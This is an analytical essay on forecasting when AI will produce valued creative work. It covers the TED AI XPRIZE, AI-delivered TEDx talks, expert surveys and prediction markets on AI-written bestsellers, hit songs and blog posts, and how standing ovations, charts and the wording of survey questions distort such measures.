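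Kerstin Dautenhahn, a professor of AI at the University of Hertfordshire, thought the main challenge for robots was to interact with the world, for example by finding their way around a room or through a conversation. She saw nothing in the rules that tested this. Goodman compared the prize with the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-like chatbot, which he called "a complete failure" at advancing the science. Chatbots in such contests often misled the judges by telling canned jokes instead of giving relevant answers.

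Dautenhahn's objection matters less to a forecaster than to someone deciding what to fund, because the date when an AI wins a contest can be worth predicting even if the contest is a poor use of researchers' time. The canned jokes are a more serious problem for forecasting, because they show that an audience can reward a machine for something other than what the contest is meant to measure.

Diamandis argued that the competition could speed up AI in fields as varied as biological research, exploration and health care, but he did not explain how a machine that wrote talks would help a biologist. His argument now looks stronger than his critics allowed, because the large language models that can write a talk on almost any subject can also write software and prove theorems. The prize did not contribute to their development. Gizmodo had hoped that the entrants would not be "glorified chatbots"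 that looked up stored responses, and the systems that can now write such talks are chatbots that compose their answers.

Anderson made a more modest case, hoping the prize would help people and machines learn to work together. He predicted that AI would amaze people "within a few years". He also suggested that the best way to create and communicate ideas might be for people and machines to collaborate, but said he had "no idea how this ends up".

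### How the prize changed

On 17 February 2016, Diamandis returned to the TED stage with David Kenny, the head of IBM's Watson division, to announce the $5 million IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, also presented by TED. Stephanie Wander, a prize designer at XPRIZE, told Digital Trends (2016) that the new competition had grown out of the 2014 plan. She said the organisers had asked the public for ideas and then chosen a more "open" model. Each team would set its own goal for using AI to tackle a major world problem.

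At first it was unclear whether an AI would still give the talk. TED Blog's *IBM Watson offers $5 million prize for an AI X Prize presented* (2016) said that three finalists, either "AIs, or AI-human partnerships", would each give a talk about their work at TED2020. The audience would choose the winner, partly on "the quality of their AI's talk". AFP's *X Prize aims to show AI is friend not foe* (2016) also reported that the three teams would use AI to deliver their talks. In *At TED2020, 3 AI programs will give a talk on stage* (2016), Gorey guessed that an AI competing alone would be more likely to win than a partnership.

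The guidelines XPRIZE (2016) published for the launch had no such requirement. They listed seven criteria, including technical maturity, practicality, likely impact and ethics, and all seven concerned the team's project. The novelty criterion applied to the technology, not to anything said on stage. A team could have won with a human speaker and a dull talk if the judges and the audience liked its technology.

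Replacing the ovation with a vote also meant that a poor talk could win. A vote among three finalists always produces a winner, whereas an audience can stay seated if no talk deserves an ovation.

More than 150 teams registered. By January 2020 the judges had narrowed the field to ten, none of which was building a machine to give talks. According to The Robot Report's *IBM Watson AI XPRIZE announces 10 semifinalist teams* (2020), one team was developing trash cans that sorted waste, another was using medical scanners to spare male chicks from slaughter, and a third was building online tutors.

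The semifinalists presented their work at TED's New York headquarters in February 2020, and the judges chose three finalists. The audience at TED2020 was still supposed to pick the winner that April, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented this, and the competition ended online in June 2021. According to XPRIZE's *AI to solve global issues*, a jury gave the $3 million grand prize to Zzapp Malaria, an Israeli company that uses satellite images and other data to plan local campaigns against malaria. Aifred Health, which helps doctors choose treatments for depression, won $1 million. Marinus Analytics, which helps police find victims of sex trafficking, won $500,000. The public voted only on a separate award for the "Most Inspiring Team", according to Realnews Magazine (2021), and Zzapp won that too.

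The competition lost its final on the TED stage and the audience's deciding vote because of the pandemic. But the organisers had dropped the rest of the 2014 idea years earlier: the AI speaker, the ban on human help, the subject chosen at short notice, Anderson's two questions and the standing ovation.

This would have caused trouble for anyone who wrote a forecast question about the prize. "Will a team win the AI XPRIZE presented by TED by the end of 2021?" would arguably have resolved yes, because of a malaria project run by people. "Will an AI win the prize with a talk that earns a standing ovation?" would have resolved no, even though no AI had attempted one. A forecaster in 2014 should also have allowed for a good chance that the organisers would change the plan, since they had announced the prize without final rules, money or a deadline.

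### AI talks at TED and TEDx events

Other people tried parts of the original idea without a prize. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, gave a talk at the 2019 TED conference. When TED released the video, she gave the talk's opening lines, about what new ice cream flavours AI might develop, to the early language model GPT-2 to see how it would continue. The output began with the flavour "Noodle", moved on to protein foods, listed "soups" among some exciting new product categories, praised the food processor business, and ended with "Thank you" (AI Weirdness, 2019).

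GPT-2's text had the enthusiastic tone of a TED talk but no substance. Shane published it online as a joke and did not deliver it on stage.

Her experiment took place five years after Goodman said he could imagine a machine preparing a talk on a random topic within five years. It is not a fair test of his guess, because GPT-2 only continued the text it was given and could not look anything up. IBM's Project Debater, a system built for the purpose, came much closer in February 2019. It had 15 minutes to prepare a four-minute speech in favour of subsidising preschools, which it gave in a live debate in San Francisco against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. The audience found Natarajan more persuasive. Goodman's guess was therefore about right for a specialised system, if the speech only had to be competent, not admired. General-purpose chatbots took a few years longer. Today they can easily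 meet that part of the 2014 challenge, since they can search the web and write a three-minute talk in far less than 30 minutes.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, speakers began to use it at TEDx events. In the Dutch city of Alkmaar, Hans van Dam gave a talk of about ten minutes that ChatGPT had written. The company he founded, the Conversation Design Institute, which trains people to design chatbots, called it the world's first TED talk written by ChatGPT. At TEDxBorrowdale, the audience saw an AI-generated image of the speaker James Skinner. In the transcript of Skinner's *ChatGPT, AI, and the Crazy Future That Already Happened*, the figure says that AI created its image and voice, the text of the speech and the background music.

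The most ambitious attempt was a Melbourne event of eight talks, all delivered by AI avatars. TEDxMelbourne's *No People Required?* describes a great deal of human work, although its subtitle says AI "designed, curated and delivered" the event. The organisers chose the software, gave it topics and wrote prompts to guide each talk. They used AI to find patterns in more than 400 earlier TEDxMelbourne talks and used those patterns to improve the prompts. They also checked the facts, edited the texts for flow and structure, and designed a voice and appearance for each avatar.

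The talks covered subjects such as AI ethics and AI in medicine. The avatars appeared on a screen, with slightly robotic faces and awkward gestures. Audience members said it took effort to stay engaged, and one closed their eyes and pretended to be listening to a podcast. During the breaks, people talked more about how the organisers had made the event than about what the avatars had said. Jon Yeo, the head of curation, concluded that AI could produce a draft in minutes but lacked the subtlety to tell a compelling story.

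That is poor evidence about the ideas in the talks. The listeners knew that AI had written them, and the delivery was so distracting that a good idea might have gone unnoticed. The article also says that AI text at the time often lacked the rhythm and coherence of human language, which is much less true of current models. But the event does show that if an "AI-delivered" talk contains a brilliant argument, someone may still have to work out whether it came from the model, the prompts or the editing.

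There seems to be no well-known case from 2024 to 2026 of an AI giving its own talk at a TED event, let alone receiving a standing ovation. Local groups hold many TEDx events, so there may have been minor examples. The lack of well-known cases may only reflect whom the organisers invite, since they have little reason to invite a chatbot now that anyone can use one at home.

### What a standing ovation would show

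A robot that did no thinking has already done well with a TEDx audience. Will Jackson, the director of the robot maker Engineered Arts, was too busy to prepare a live talk for TEDxTruro in Cornwall, so he had his company's robot, RoboThespian, give it. Jackson wrote the 15-minute talk and recorded it in his own voice, and a colleague animated the robot to match.

Engineered Arts quotes one of the event's organisers as saying that RoboThespian got some of the biggest laughs of the day. The company sells and rents out the robot, so it has an interest in reporting this. But people plausibly did laugh, since Jackson had written the jokes and the speaker was a robot. If the audience had also stood up, a video of the event would have looked just like the scene that Anderson and Diamandis had imagined.

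Goodwill makes applause even harder to interpret. Ai-Da, a humanoid robot that draws and paints, gave a twelve-minute talk about art and AI at TEDxOxford. The marketing writer PR Smith noted that the audience clapped "politely". People usually clap at the end of a talk whether or not they have learned anything, and they may give a historic first a standing ovation out of the same goodwill. It would also have been hard to know whose ideas they were applauding, since Ai-Da's creator, Aidan Meller, told RIBA Journal that the robot converses using an "indistinguishable mix" of human input and a language model.

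Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems give 100 talks and 10 of them contain an original idea worth hearing. Audiences give standing ovations to 60 percent of these 10, and to 40 percent of the other 90 because they have never seen an AI give a talk before. That makes 6 ovations for talks with a good idea and 36 for talks without one, so only about 14 percent of ovations go to talks with a good idea. Now suppose the novelty wears off and audiences stand for just 5 percent of the talks without a good idea. Those talks would get 4.5 ovations on average, and about 57 percent of all ovations would go to talks with a good idea.

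An ovation for the hundredth AI talk is therefore much better evidence of the talk's quality than the same ovation for the first. But the 2014 prize was for the first AI to earn an ovation, when the audience would be most impressed simply by seeing a machine on stage.

Repeated attempts add to the problem. If each talk without a good idea has a 20 percent chance of an ovation, and the audiences react independently, the chance of at least one ovation in ten such talks is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A forecaster could therefore expect an AI to win within ten tries without expecting any of the talks to contain an original thought.

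Audience members do not judge independently of each other either. When people in the front rows stand, those behind them have to stand to see the stage, and anyone who stays seated may feel rude. A few dozen enthusiasts can get a large hall to stand. An ovation from 1,000 people may therefore reflect far fewer than 1,000 separate judgements.

An ovation can also be too strict a test. Many talks with good ideas get only ordinary applause because the speaker is dull or the subject is technical. An AI with a real insight into a tax law or a protein could fail for the same reasons, or because a strange voice or face badly distracts the audience, as happened with the Melbourne avatars.

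The ovation is public and easy to confirm from a video, and TED audiences have heard enough good talks to make comparisons. It would be fairly good evidence that an AI had given a performance people enjoyed. If that is the milestone, the rules need only define a standing ovation clearly and strictly limit human help.

An audience that didn't know an AI had written a talk wouldn't be curious about the machine. Built In's *Can an AI Write a Speech Better Than a Human?* describes two speakers who wrote the opening of a conference speech, had an AI continue it to about 3,000 words, and agreed to present the whole text as their own work. The AI's part often wandered in odd directions. Even if a speech like this got a standing ovation, the audience might have admired the two people reading it rather than the ideas.

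## Surveys and crowd forecasts of bestsellers, hit songs and films

Bestseller lists and music charts are published every week and count purchases by many thousands of people, whereas a standing ovation depends on one audience. This makes books and songs good subjects for forecasts about creative work by AI.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, sent such questions to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21 percent) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong views on the future of AI would not be more likely to answer. Those who replied had fewer citations and had spent somewhat less time in the field than those who did not.

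The survey included 32 milestones. Several concern writing or music, including these three:

- "a novel or short story good enough to make it" onto the New York Times best-seller list
- "a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40", which the AI must deliver as a complete audio file
- a high-school history essay, for example on whaling and the industrial revolution, that earns high marks and gets past "plagiarism detectors"

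Respondents estimated when each milestone would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. They were told to ignore whether any would. The questions are therefore about capability, even though two of them mention public charts.

Each respondent considered only a few milestones, so the samples were small, with 27 people forecasting the bestseller, 38 the song and 42 the essay. The median forecasts were 33 years for the bestseller (about 2049), 11.4 years for the song (about 2027) and 9.6 years for the essay (about 2026).

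### How many answers became one date

Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 15 and 90 percent within 40. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's three points. One adjustable number sets the curve's shape and another stretches it over a shorter or longer period. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent, and it can differ from the date the middle respondent gave.

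*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a second survey, conducted mostly in autumn 2019, with a median forecast of 2034 for the bestseller. It gave the 2016 figure as 2059, ten years later than the figure in the 2017 paper.

Zhang and colleagues used the same answers from 2016 but combined them differently. They took the median of everyone's shape numbers and the median of everyone's stretch numbers, then drew a single curve from the two, instead of averaging the probabilities.

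The method used to combine forecasts can change the resulting date considerably. Suppose one researcher is certain that AI will write a bestseller within 10 years, while two others both give a 25 percent chance within 30 years and a 50 percent chance within 50 years. Averaging the probabilities gives a date 30 years away, when the average is (100 + 25 + 25) / 3, or 50 percent. Taking the median gives 50 years, because the two cautious researchers agree and the confident one's forecast doesn't affect the median.

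The real answers had a similar pattern. Twelve people gave probabilities for the bestseller in 2016, and their median chance of success within ten years was 1 percent. The mean was 19 percent because a few people gave much higher figures, up to 70 percent.

Zhang and colleagues chose the second method because earlier research had found it more accurate and less sensitive to extreme answers. They also published results from the first method, so readers can compare results produced by the same method.

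Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. About 250 people considered each milestone, far more than before. The paper plots most of the forecast dates on a chart without printing them, but reports that nearly all the tasks, including the book, the song and the essay, were given at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, added that the expected wait for a bestseller had fallen by more than half since the 2022 survey, with the new forecast at about 2030. This implies that the 2022 forecast was roughly 2036 or later.

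| Survey and method | Bestseller | Top 40 song | History essay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016, average probabilities | 2049.5 | 2027.9 | 2026.0 |
| 2016, median curve | 2058.8 | 2038.9 | 2025.3 |
| 2019, average probabilities | 2034.8 | 2028.0 | 2026.3 |
| 2019, median curve | 2034.1 | 2031.2 | 2026.9 |
| 2022 | about 2036 or later | – | – |
| 2023 | about 2030 | by 2033 | by 2033 |

The forecast for the bestseller moved almost 25 years closer between 2016 and 2019 using the median curve, but fewer than 15 years closer using average probabilities. The forecast for the song moved nearly eight years closer by one method and not at all by the other. Comparing the 2049 in the first paper with the 2034 in the second also mixes the two methods, although in this case the 2019 result is nearly the same either way.

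The questions had changed too. In 2019 the AI had to write a novel that actually "reaches" the list, and respondents estimated when this would be "achieved and made public". The song likewise had to reach the Top 40, and the high-school essay became a ten-page essay for a college class. Because the book and song questions now asked about actual events, their dates should have been later if opinions had stayed the same. The bestseller's date was earlier, which suggests that researchers had become more optimistic about AI writing.

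The evidence for this is thin. Only 35 people answered the bestseller question in 2019, and the difference from 2016 narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The only person who answered it in both surveys moved from an even chance within 50 years to an even chance within 70.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Both surveys used two forms of question. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until an event had a given chance of happening, such as 50 percent. The other half estimated the chance of it happening within a given number of years, such as ten. Someone with a settled opinion should give consistent answers to both, but people who estimate years tend to give much earlier forecasts.

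The individual answers from 2016, which Zhang and colleagues tabulated, show this for all three milestones.

| Milestone | Supplied years: median wait for a 50% chance | Supplied probabilities: median chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| History essay | 7 years | 25%, 50%, 90% |
| Top 40 song | 10 years | 28%, 50%, 90% |
| Bestseller | 30 years | 1%, 20%, 62% |

For the song, the median year given for an even chance was 2026 in one group and 2036 in the other. For the essay, the gap was 13 years. Only 12 to 22 people answered each version, so chance may explain some of the difference, but the same effect appears in much larger samples.

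In 2023, researchers forecast when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who answered in years put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, and those who answered in probabilities put it 34 years away. In a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues, the forecast wait for a similar milestone was about 43 percent shorter when people answered in years. Zhang and colleagues reported the difference as 57 percent, but their statistical model used logarithms, so its coefficient of −0.570 means that the wait was multiplied by about 0.57.

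Nobody has established which form of question is more accurate, so the surveys give them equal weight. The gap may arise partly because people asked for the year when the chance reaches 90 percent cannot answer "never", although one respondent in 2019 came close by giving the bestseller a 90 percent chance in 3,000 years. People asked for the probability ten years from now can also cautiously write a low number without thinking about when it would rise to 50 percent.

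The choice of years also matters. In 2016 the fixed years were 10, 20 and 50, but for the milestones in 2019 they were 1, 5 and 10. The median respondent in 2019 gave the bestseller a 20 percent chance within ten years. For most people in this group, the date when the chance reached 50 percent therefore came entirely from extending the fitted curve beyond ten years.

The wording of the milestone can have an even larger effect. In 2023, respondents forecast that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 but would not be able to take over every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years, but suggested that thinking about particular jobs first might have made respondents more cautious.

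### The milestones in December 2026

The history essay was feasible by 2023 at the latest. In March of that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. The phrase "plagiarism detectors" is the main point open to dispute. In 2016 it meant software that looks for copied passages, which a newly written essay would usually pass. Schools have since adopted software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. A strict scorer might require the essay to pass those AI detectors too, but the researchers were not asked about them.

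How accurate this forecast was depends on which half of the sample one uses. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the expected dates with the actual ones and marked the essay as arriving in 2023, exactly on time. His expected dates match the median answers of the people who gave years. The essay arrived about three years before the combined forecast of 2026 and 13 years before the median answer of the people who gave probabilities.

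The song forecast is harder to score. Since 2024, services such as Suno and Udio have produced complete songs, with vocals, from a short written request. In November 2025, a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated country act, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough to lead that chart, because so few people now buy downloads. "US Top 40" most naturally means the first 40 places on the Billboard Hot 100, which combines streaming, radio and sales. There seems to be no undisputed case of a song made entirely by AI reaching those places.

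The song milestone is still open under the 2019 wording, and its median dates of 2028 and 2031 have not yet arrived. The 2016 wording only requires the song to be good enough, and a reasonable scorer could say AI has already met that standard.

A related milestone was for AI to produce a song that experienced listeners could not distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. The median forecast in 2016 was about 2027. In April 2023 an anonymous musician released "Heart on My Sleeve", which used convincing AI imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. The song met the requirement about sound, but it did not show that AI could compose, because a person had written it.

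The two wordings differ most for the bestseller. No publisher appears to have announced that a novel written entirely by AI has reached the New York Times list, so this has probably not happened, though one could have reached it secretly under a person's name. Current models can write a whole novel, and some would say that the list has included worse, but that is a matter of taste, and the "good enough" wording gives no way to settle it.

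The 2016 survey asked when AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, which does not admit computers. Zhang and colleagues counted this milestone as met in 2019, when the program Pluribus beat top professionals in a separate contest. Playing against professionals is a fair substitute for the tournament. There is no such substitute for a novel reaching the bestseller list, because that depends on how many people buy it.

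Taken together, the 2016 forecasts were reasonably accurate at first. They implied that about four milestones would be met by the start of 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two, which was within the expected range. But some forecasts for particular tasks were badly wrong. AI beat the standard human scores on Atari games in 2020, while the 2016 median forecast was late 2033. The error was larger for mathematics. In 2023, researchers thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, about three years later, although the milestone also required the AI to work without further human input.

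This is a reason to distrust the late dates for the bestseller. The researchers who put it 33 years away in 2016 also thought AI would take 33.8 years to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. They were far too cautious about mathematics and may have been equally wrong about novels, although skill at proofs doesn't guarantee skill at fiction.

Another reason for caution is that the expected wait for a bestseller fell by more than half between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT appeared. Researchers were right to respond to such strong evidence, but a forecast that changes this much in a year is a better guide to what researchers have recently seen than to what will happen in 2040.

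### What a bestseller list measures

The New York Times compiles its bestseller lists from weekly sales that selected shops and online retailers report, and does not assess the books' quality. A novel that sells 10,000 copies in its first week will usually rank higher than one that sells 1,000 copies a week for a year, even though the second reaches five times as many readers.

In 2013, J. K. Rowling published the crime novel *The Cuckoo's Calling* under the name Robert Galbraith. Reviewers liked it, but it sold modestly. In July a newspaper revealed that she had written it, and within days it topped Amazon's sales chart. The text was the same, so the increase must have come from her name and the publicity.

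Price and organised buying also affect bestseller lists. When the lists gave more weight to e-books, groups of romance and thriller writers got onto them by selling collections of novels for 99 cents. In 2017 the New York Times removed *Handbook for Mortals* from its young-adult list within a day, after other writers noticed suspicious bulk orders. The newspaper tries to detect such orders, but it has no reason to correct for an ordinary advertising campaign.

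Buyers also copy one another. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited about 14,000 people to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants chose independently, seeing only the titles. The others, in eight groups, could also see how often members of their own group had downloaded each song. Songs that did very well among the independent listeners seldom failed in the groups, and the worst seldom succeeded, but luck mattered a great deal for the songs in between. One song that ranked 26th among the independent listeners came first in one group and 40th in another.

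Quality affects whether a work charts, but a forecaster who judges quality by the charts can be wrong in both directions. A celebrity could put their name on a mediocre AI novel and sell enough copies in a week to make the chart. An excellent AI novel could miss the chart because publishers refuse it, shops won't stock it or readers avoid it on principle.

It helps to forecast each step towards an openly AI-written bestseller separately. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI will be able to write a good enough novel by 2030, a 50 percent chance that, if it can, someone will openly publish and promote one in time, and a 30 percent chance that, if they do, it will reach the bestseller list. The chance of a bestseller by this route is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12 percent.

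### Crowd forecasts

The surveys asked experts in AI, few of whom know much about selling books. On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can forecast an event and later receive a score for accuracy. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones, so the median can change within days of a new model or a publishing scandal, while the surveys come out years apart.

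A crowd's median is less informative when few people have answered. With only five answers, one more can shift the date considerably. The spread matters as much as the median. A median of 2030 is more informative if most forecasters expect the event between 2029 and 2032 than if many think it will take until 2060. If nobody has answered a question, any starting value displayed on its page is not a forecast.

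Crowd forecasters also answer the question as written, which can differ from the question that interests the reader. A question might ask when an AI-generated film will be number one on a streaming service, but a film can reach number one without being praised. Netflix ranks films by total hours watched divided by running time, so a film that many people abandon halfway can still rank high. A service can also put a film at the top of its home page or release it in a week without much competition. The first AI-generated film might become a hit because people are curious about it. The question also has to specify how much of the film AI must make, since software could generate every image for a script that a person wrote.

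A New York Times article written by AI would be even weaker evidence of original thought. The Associated Press has used software to write routine reports on company earnings since 2014, and a current chatbot can write a competent news story in seconds. The Times could print one whenever its editors wanted to, so a forecast of when it will do so is mainly a forecast of editorial policy. A short item about the weather might be enough to fulfill the forecast.

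## Predicting when AI will write blog posts worth reading

Good blog posts should be among the earliest signs that AI can produce ideas people value. Anyone can publish one for free, whereas a novel needs buyers and a newspaper article needs an editor. A post can also be short, and one modest idea is enough to make it worth reading.

In March 2025 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why hardly anyone chose to read what AI wrote, even though many people expected it to outperform humans at nearly everything within a few years.

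### Nostalgebraist's argument

The argument in nostalgebraist (2025), *When Will LLMs Become Human-Level Bloggers?*, where "LLM" is short for large language model, has four premises:

1. Many well-informed people expect "powerful AI" by 2030, and the AI company Anthropic expects it in late 2026 or 2027. Such a system would be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" and could "write extremely good novels".
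2. Writing a good blog post is far easier than these things, so powerful AI could do it.
3. Current models cannot do it.
4. Nothing that AI developers are already doing will obviously supply what is missing.

Nostalgebraist concluded that people who expect powerful AI soon should be able to explain when and how models will learn to blog well. This is a challenge to those forecasters, not an attempt to prove them wrong.

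The evidence for the third premise was mostly about what people read. Almost nobody read blogs that AI had mainly written, except as demonstrations or jokes. One exception was Nostalgebraist's AI-written blog, which ran from 2019 to 2023. Even people who were enthusiastic about AI thought poorly of its prose. They did read chatbots' answers, but usually to get a fact or judgement they had asked for.

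For the fourth premise, nostalgebraist considered the likely remedies. More data seemed unlikely to help, because models had already trained on a huge number of blog posts and knew plenty that would make good subjects. Developers were also training models on mathematics and coding puzzles, where a program can check the answer. This practice doesn't obviously teach a model to recognise an idea worth blogging about, though finding one might well require thinking for a long time. Some people expected automated AI researchers to solve any remaining problems. Nostalgebraist replied that if those researchers were clever enough to do so, they should already be good at blogging, and somebody would still have to explain how they got that way.

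A post met nostalgebraist's standard if readers with roughly nostalgebraist's tastes would have found it plainly good had a person written it. It did not have to be groundbreaking. The standard excluded any strange new kind of text that gave readers a feeling of insight without resembling anything a person would write. This exclusion is sensible but hard to apply, because readers who feel they have learned something can't always tell whether they have. A forecaster could ask readers to explain the post's main point a month later, or have a specialist check it.

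Someone who accepts the second premise and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 must also think there is at least a 50 percent chance that AI will write good blog posts by then.

One commenter rejected the premise, arguing that AI does not acquire skills in the order people do. A chess program can beat grandmasters without being able to teach a beginner, so an AI might do Nobel-level science and still write dull posts. Nostalgebraist answered that the forecasters expected AI to do not only science but almost any job a person can do remotely on a computer, and many of those jobs involve writing interesting memos and research reports. It would be odd if the AI could write a fascinating post for a company's internal blog but not for a public one.

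Nostalgebraist was right about what the forecasts implied. But the commenter pointed out that forecasters can be wrong about the order in which AI acquires skills, as Hofstadter was about chess. An AI might still do Nobel-level science before it writes good blog posts.

### What the models might lack

The most popular reply to nostalgebraist was that a blogger has to find something out before writing about it. A post about a weird rock might need very little reasoning, but the writer has to have gone for a walk and noticed the rock. On this view, models write badly because they have nothing to report.

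The commenter saw no reason in principle why AI couldn't find things to report, since there is plenty to discover on the internet or in mathematics. Another thought the emphasis on fresh observation was too grand, because many good posts come from lengthy research or from clearly explaining the next step of a subject to people who are ready for it. Both looked feasible for future systems.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give an AI agent a month with a public archive and ask it to choose a finding to report. A person would also choose a finding from the archive, and then each would write up both findings. If readers liked both write-ups of the person's finding and disliked both write-ups of the AI's, the problem would be the AI's choice of finding. If they disliked everything the AI wrote, the problem would be its prose.

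Another commenter argued that a blog post can come from being surprised while learning. Someone reading a textbook may notice that a chapter contradicts what a colleague said last week, then write about what she used to think and what changed her mind. A model is trained on far more text but keeps no record of being surprised by any of it, and it writes a post only when a user later asks for one. The commenter suggested generating posts during training instead of asking the finished chatbot for them. Only the developers could try this with the best models, and they keep their training methods secret. Other commenters proposed giving a model a lasting memory and letting it run continuously, which outsiders can do.

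Preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that human raters prefer, may also be to blame. Raters tend to like balanced and helpful answers, while good bloggers often take a side and risk being wrong. The training can also cause mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few typical answers. A commenter therefore suggested using a base model, which has not had this training. The experimenter would give it a series of Scott Alexander's blog posts in date order, add a future date, and let it continue. The commenter had not heard of anyone trying this.

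### Readers' habits

Even a good AI post may go unread. In Furze (2026), *AI;DR*, the writer and consultant Leon Furze traces how people came to dismiss texts with "AI;DR", a play on "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In February 2026, a safety researcher resigned from Anthropic with a long public letter, and a developer replied that it was "kinda ai;dr", citing only how some of its sentences sounded. Two days later, a post titled "ai;dr", whose author saw no reason to read something nobody had bothered to write, reached the front page of the technology site Hacker News.

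Closing posts that sound like AI can be reasonable even if some AI posts are excellent. Suppose a post takes ten minutes to read, and 20 percent of human posts but only 2 percent of AI posts are worth it. A reader who finishes everything spends an average of 50 minutes for each good human post and 500 minutes for each good AI post. She is better off closing anything that sounds like AI, but she will miss the good AI posts and may be slow to notice if AI posts improve.

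The habit weakens nostalgebraist's third premise. A lack of popular AI bloggers shows that AI posts have a poor reputation, which they had earned by 2025, but not how good the best ones are.

One commenter disputed the premise more directly, saying that chatbots already produced a lot of text worth reading. He often preferred a chatbot's answer to a summary on LessWrong, the forum on reasoning and AI where the discussion took place. But people who ask a chatbot a question have chosen a subject they care about, and they can interrupt when the answer bores them. Another commenter compared this to puzzle video games, which can be absorbing to play but almost unwatchable because the interesting part happens in the player's head. Similarly, people's conversations with chatbots can seem brilliant to them but tedious to everyone else. A talk or a blog post has to interest people who did not ask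 for it, so the popularity of chatbots is only weak evidence that AI can write a good one.

A few pieces of AI writing interested strangers. A commenter had read one entirely AI-written piece four or five times and considered it among the best things they read in 2024. The piece made the model's plausible inventions part of its style, so it might fall under nostalgebraist's exception for works that exploit AI's weirdness. The organiser of a $300 contest for rough numerical estimates said AI had largely generated the entries and some of the best could make good blog posts.

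### The rising human standard

The commenter who preferred chatbots' answers also pointed out that the standard "as good as a human post" changes over time. People write with AI's help, so their posts may improve as the models do. Readers may also come to value only posts whose contents they can't easily get from a chatbot.

Suppose readers rate human posts at 60 out of 100 on average and AI posts at 50, and AI posts improve by 5 points a year. If human posts stay at 60, AI catches up in two years. If human posts also improve by 3 points a year because their writers use AI, AI needs five years. If they improve by 5 points a year, the gap stays at 10 points and AI never catches up.

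The commenter suggested fixing the human standard at a past year by asking when AI posts will be as good as human posts from, say, 2020. This avoids having to decide whether the human writers used AI. But readers will still have changed. Sentences that would have seemed polished in 2020 now remind people of a chatbot, so a 2026 reader may mark them down. Readers may also remember the old posts, and an idea that was fresh in 2020 may have become common. A fair test would need old posts on lasting subjects and readers who had never seen them.

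### The Alexander and Hanson markets

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, tried to make the question more precise by asking whether AI could imitate particular bloggers. He posted his questions on Manifold, a prediction market where people use play money to trade on whether an event will happen. A market's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

*Will AI convincingly mimic Scott Alexander's writing in style, depth, and insight* was about the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten. *Will an AI generate a blog post indistinguishable from Robin Hanson's writing* was about the economist who writes Overcoming Bias. Both had a deadline at the end of 2025. In July 2025, the price was 10 percent for Alexander and 81 percent for Hanson.

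Different rules may partly explain why traders seem to have thought Hanson far easier to imitate. Most importantly, if nobody published a test, the Alexander question would resolve NO, while the Hanson question would resolve N/A and Manifold would cancel the trades. The imitation of Hanson could also be shorter, at more than 2,000 words instead of more than 3,000.

The Alexander price therefore had to include the chance that someone would run a test:

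chance of YES = chance of a published test × chance of passing if there is one

The Hanson price reflected only the second factor, the chance that the imitation would pass. If an imitation of Alexander also had an 81 percent chance of passing, a 12 percent chance of a published test would put the Alexander price at 0.12 × 0.81, or about 10 percent. The rules would then account for the whole gap between the two prices, and traders would have considered the two bloggers equally easy to imitate. If traders instead gave a published test a 50 percent chance, they must have given the imitation of Alexander only a 20 percent chance of passing.

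We can't tell from the prices alone which is closer to the truth. A commenter on the Hanson market asked Barnett whether he would run the test, and thought it seemed unlikely. It takes effort to recruit at least 30 readers who know a blogger's work and have each of them read several long posts, so 12 percent is a believable figure.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the 81 percent. It was the chance of success if someone published a result, and people are more likely to run and publish a test when they expect an impressive result. Only 25 people had traded on the question, compared with 334 on the Alexander question, and they had little reason to correct a mistaken price if they expected Manifold to return their money. In March 2025, an otherwise identical version of *Will an AI generate a blog post indistinguishable from Robin Hanson's writing* with a 2030 deadline stood at 76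 percent. That was slightly lower than the price for the 2025 deadline four months later, even though better models should have made success more likely in a later test.

It seems that no test meeting the rules was published by the end of 2025. If so, the correct resolutions were NO for Alexander and N/A for Hanson. Neither resolution is evidence about the quality of AI writing, since a person who bought NO on Alexander could have been right only because nobody organised an experiment.

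### What the three tests demanded

Under Barnett's rules, an AI had to pass only one of three tests. In all three, readers knew that AI had written some of the text.

In Test A, readers saw the AI post and up to four genuine ones, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely each was to be the blogger's work. The AI post needed an average rating of at least 75 to pass. In Test B, readers saw the same kind of set and tried to pick out any post the blogger had not written. The AI passed if at least 60 percent of them failed to identify its post.

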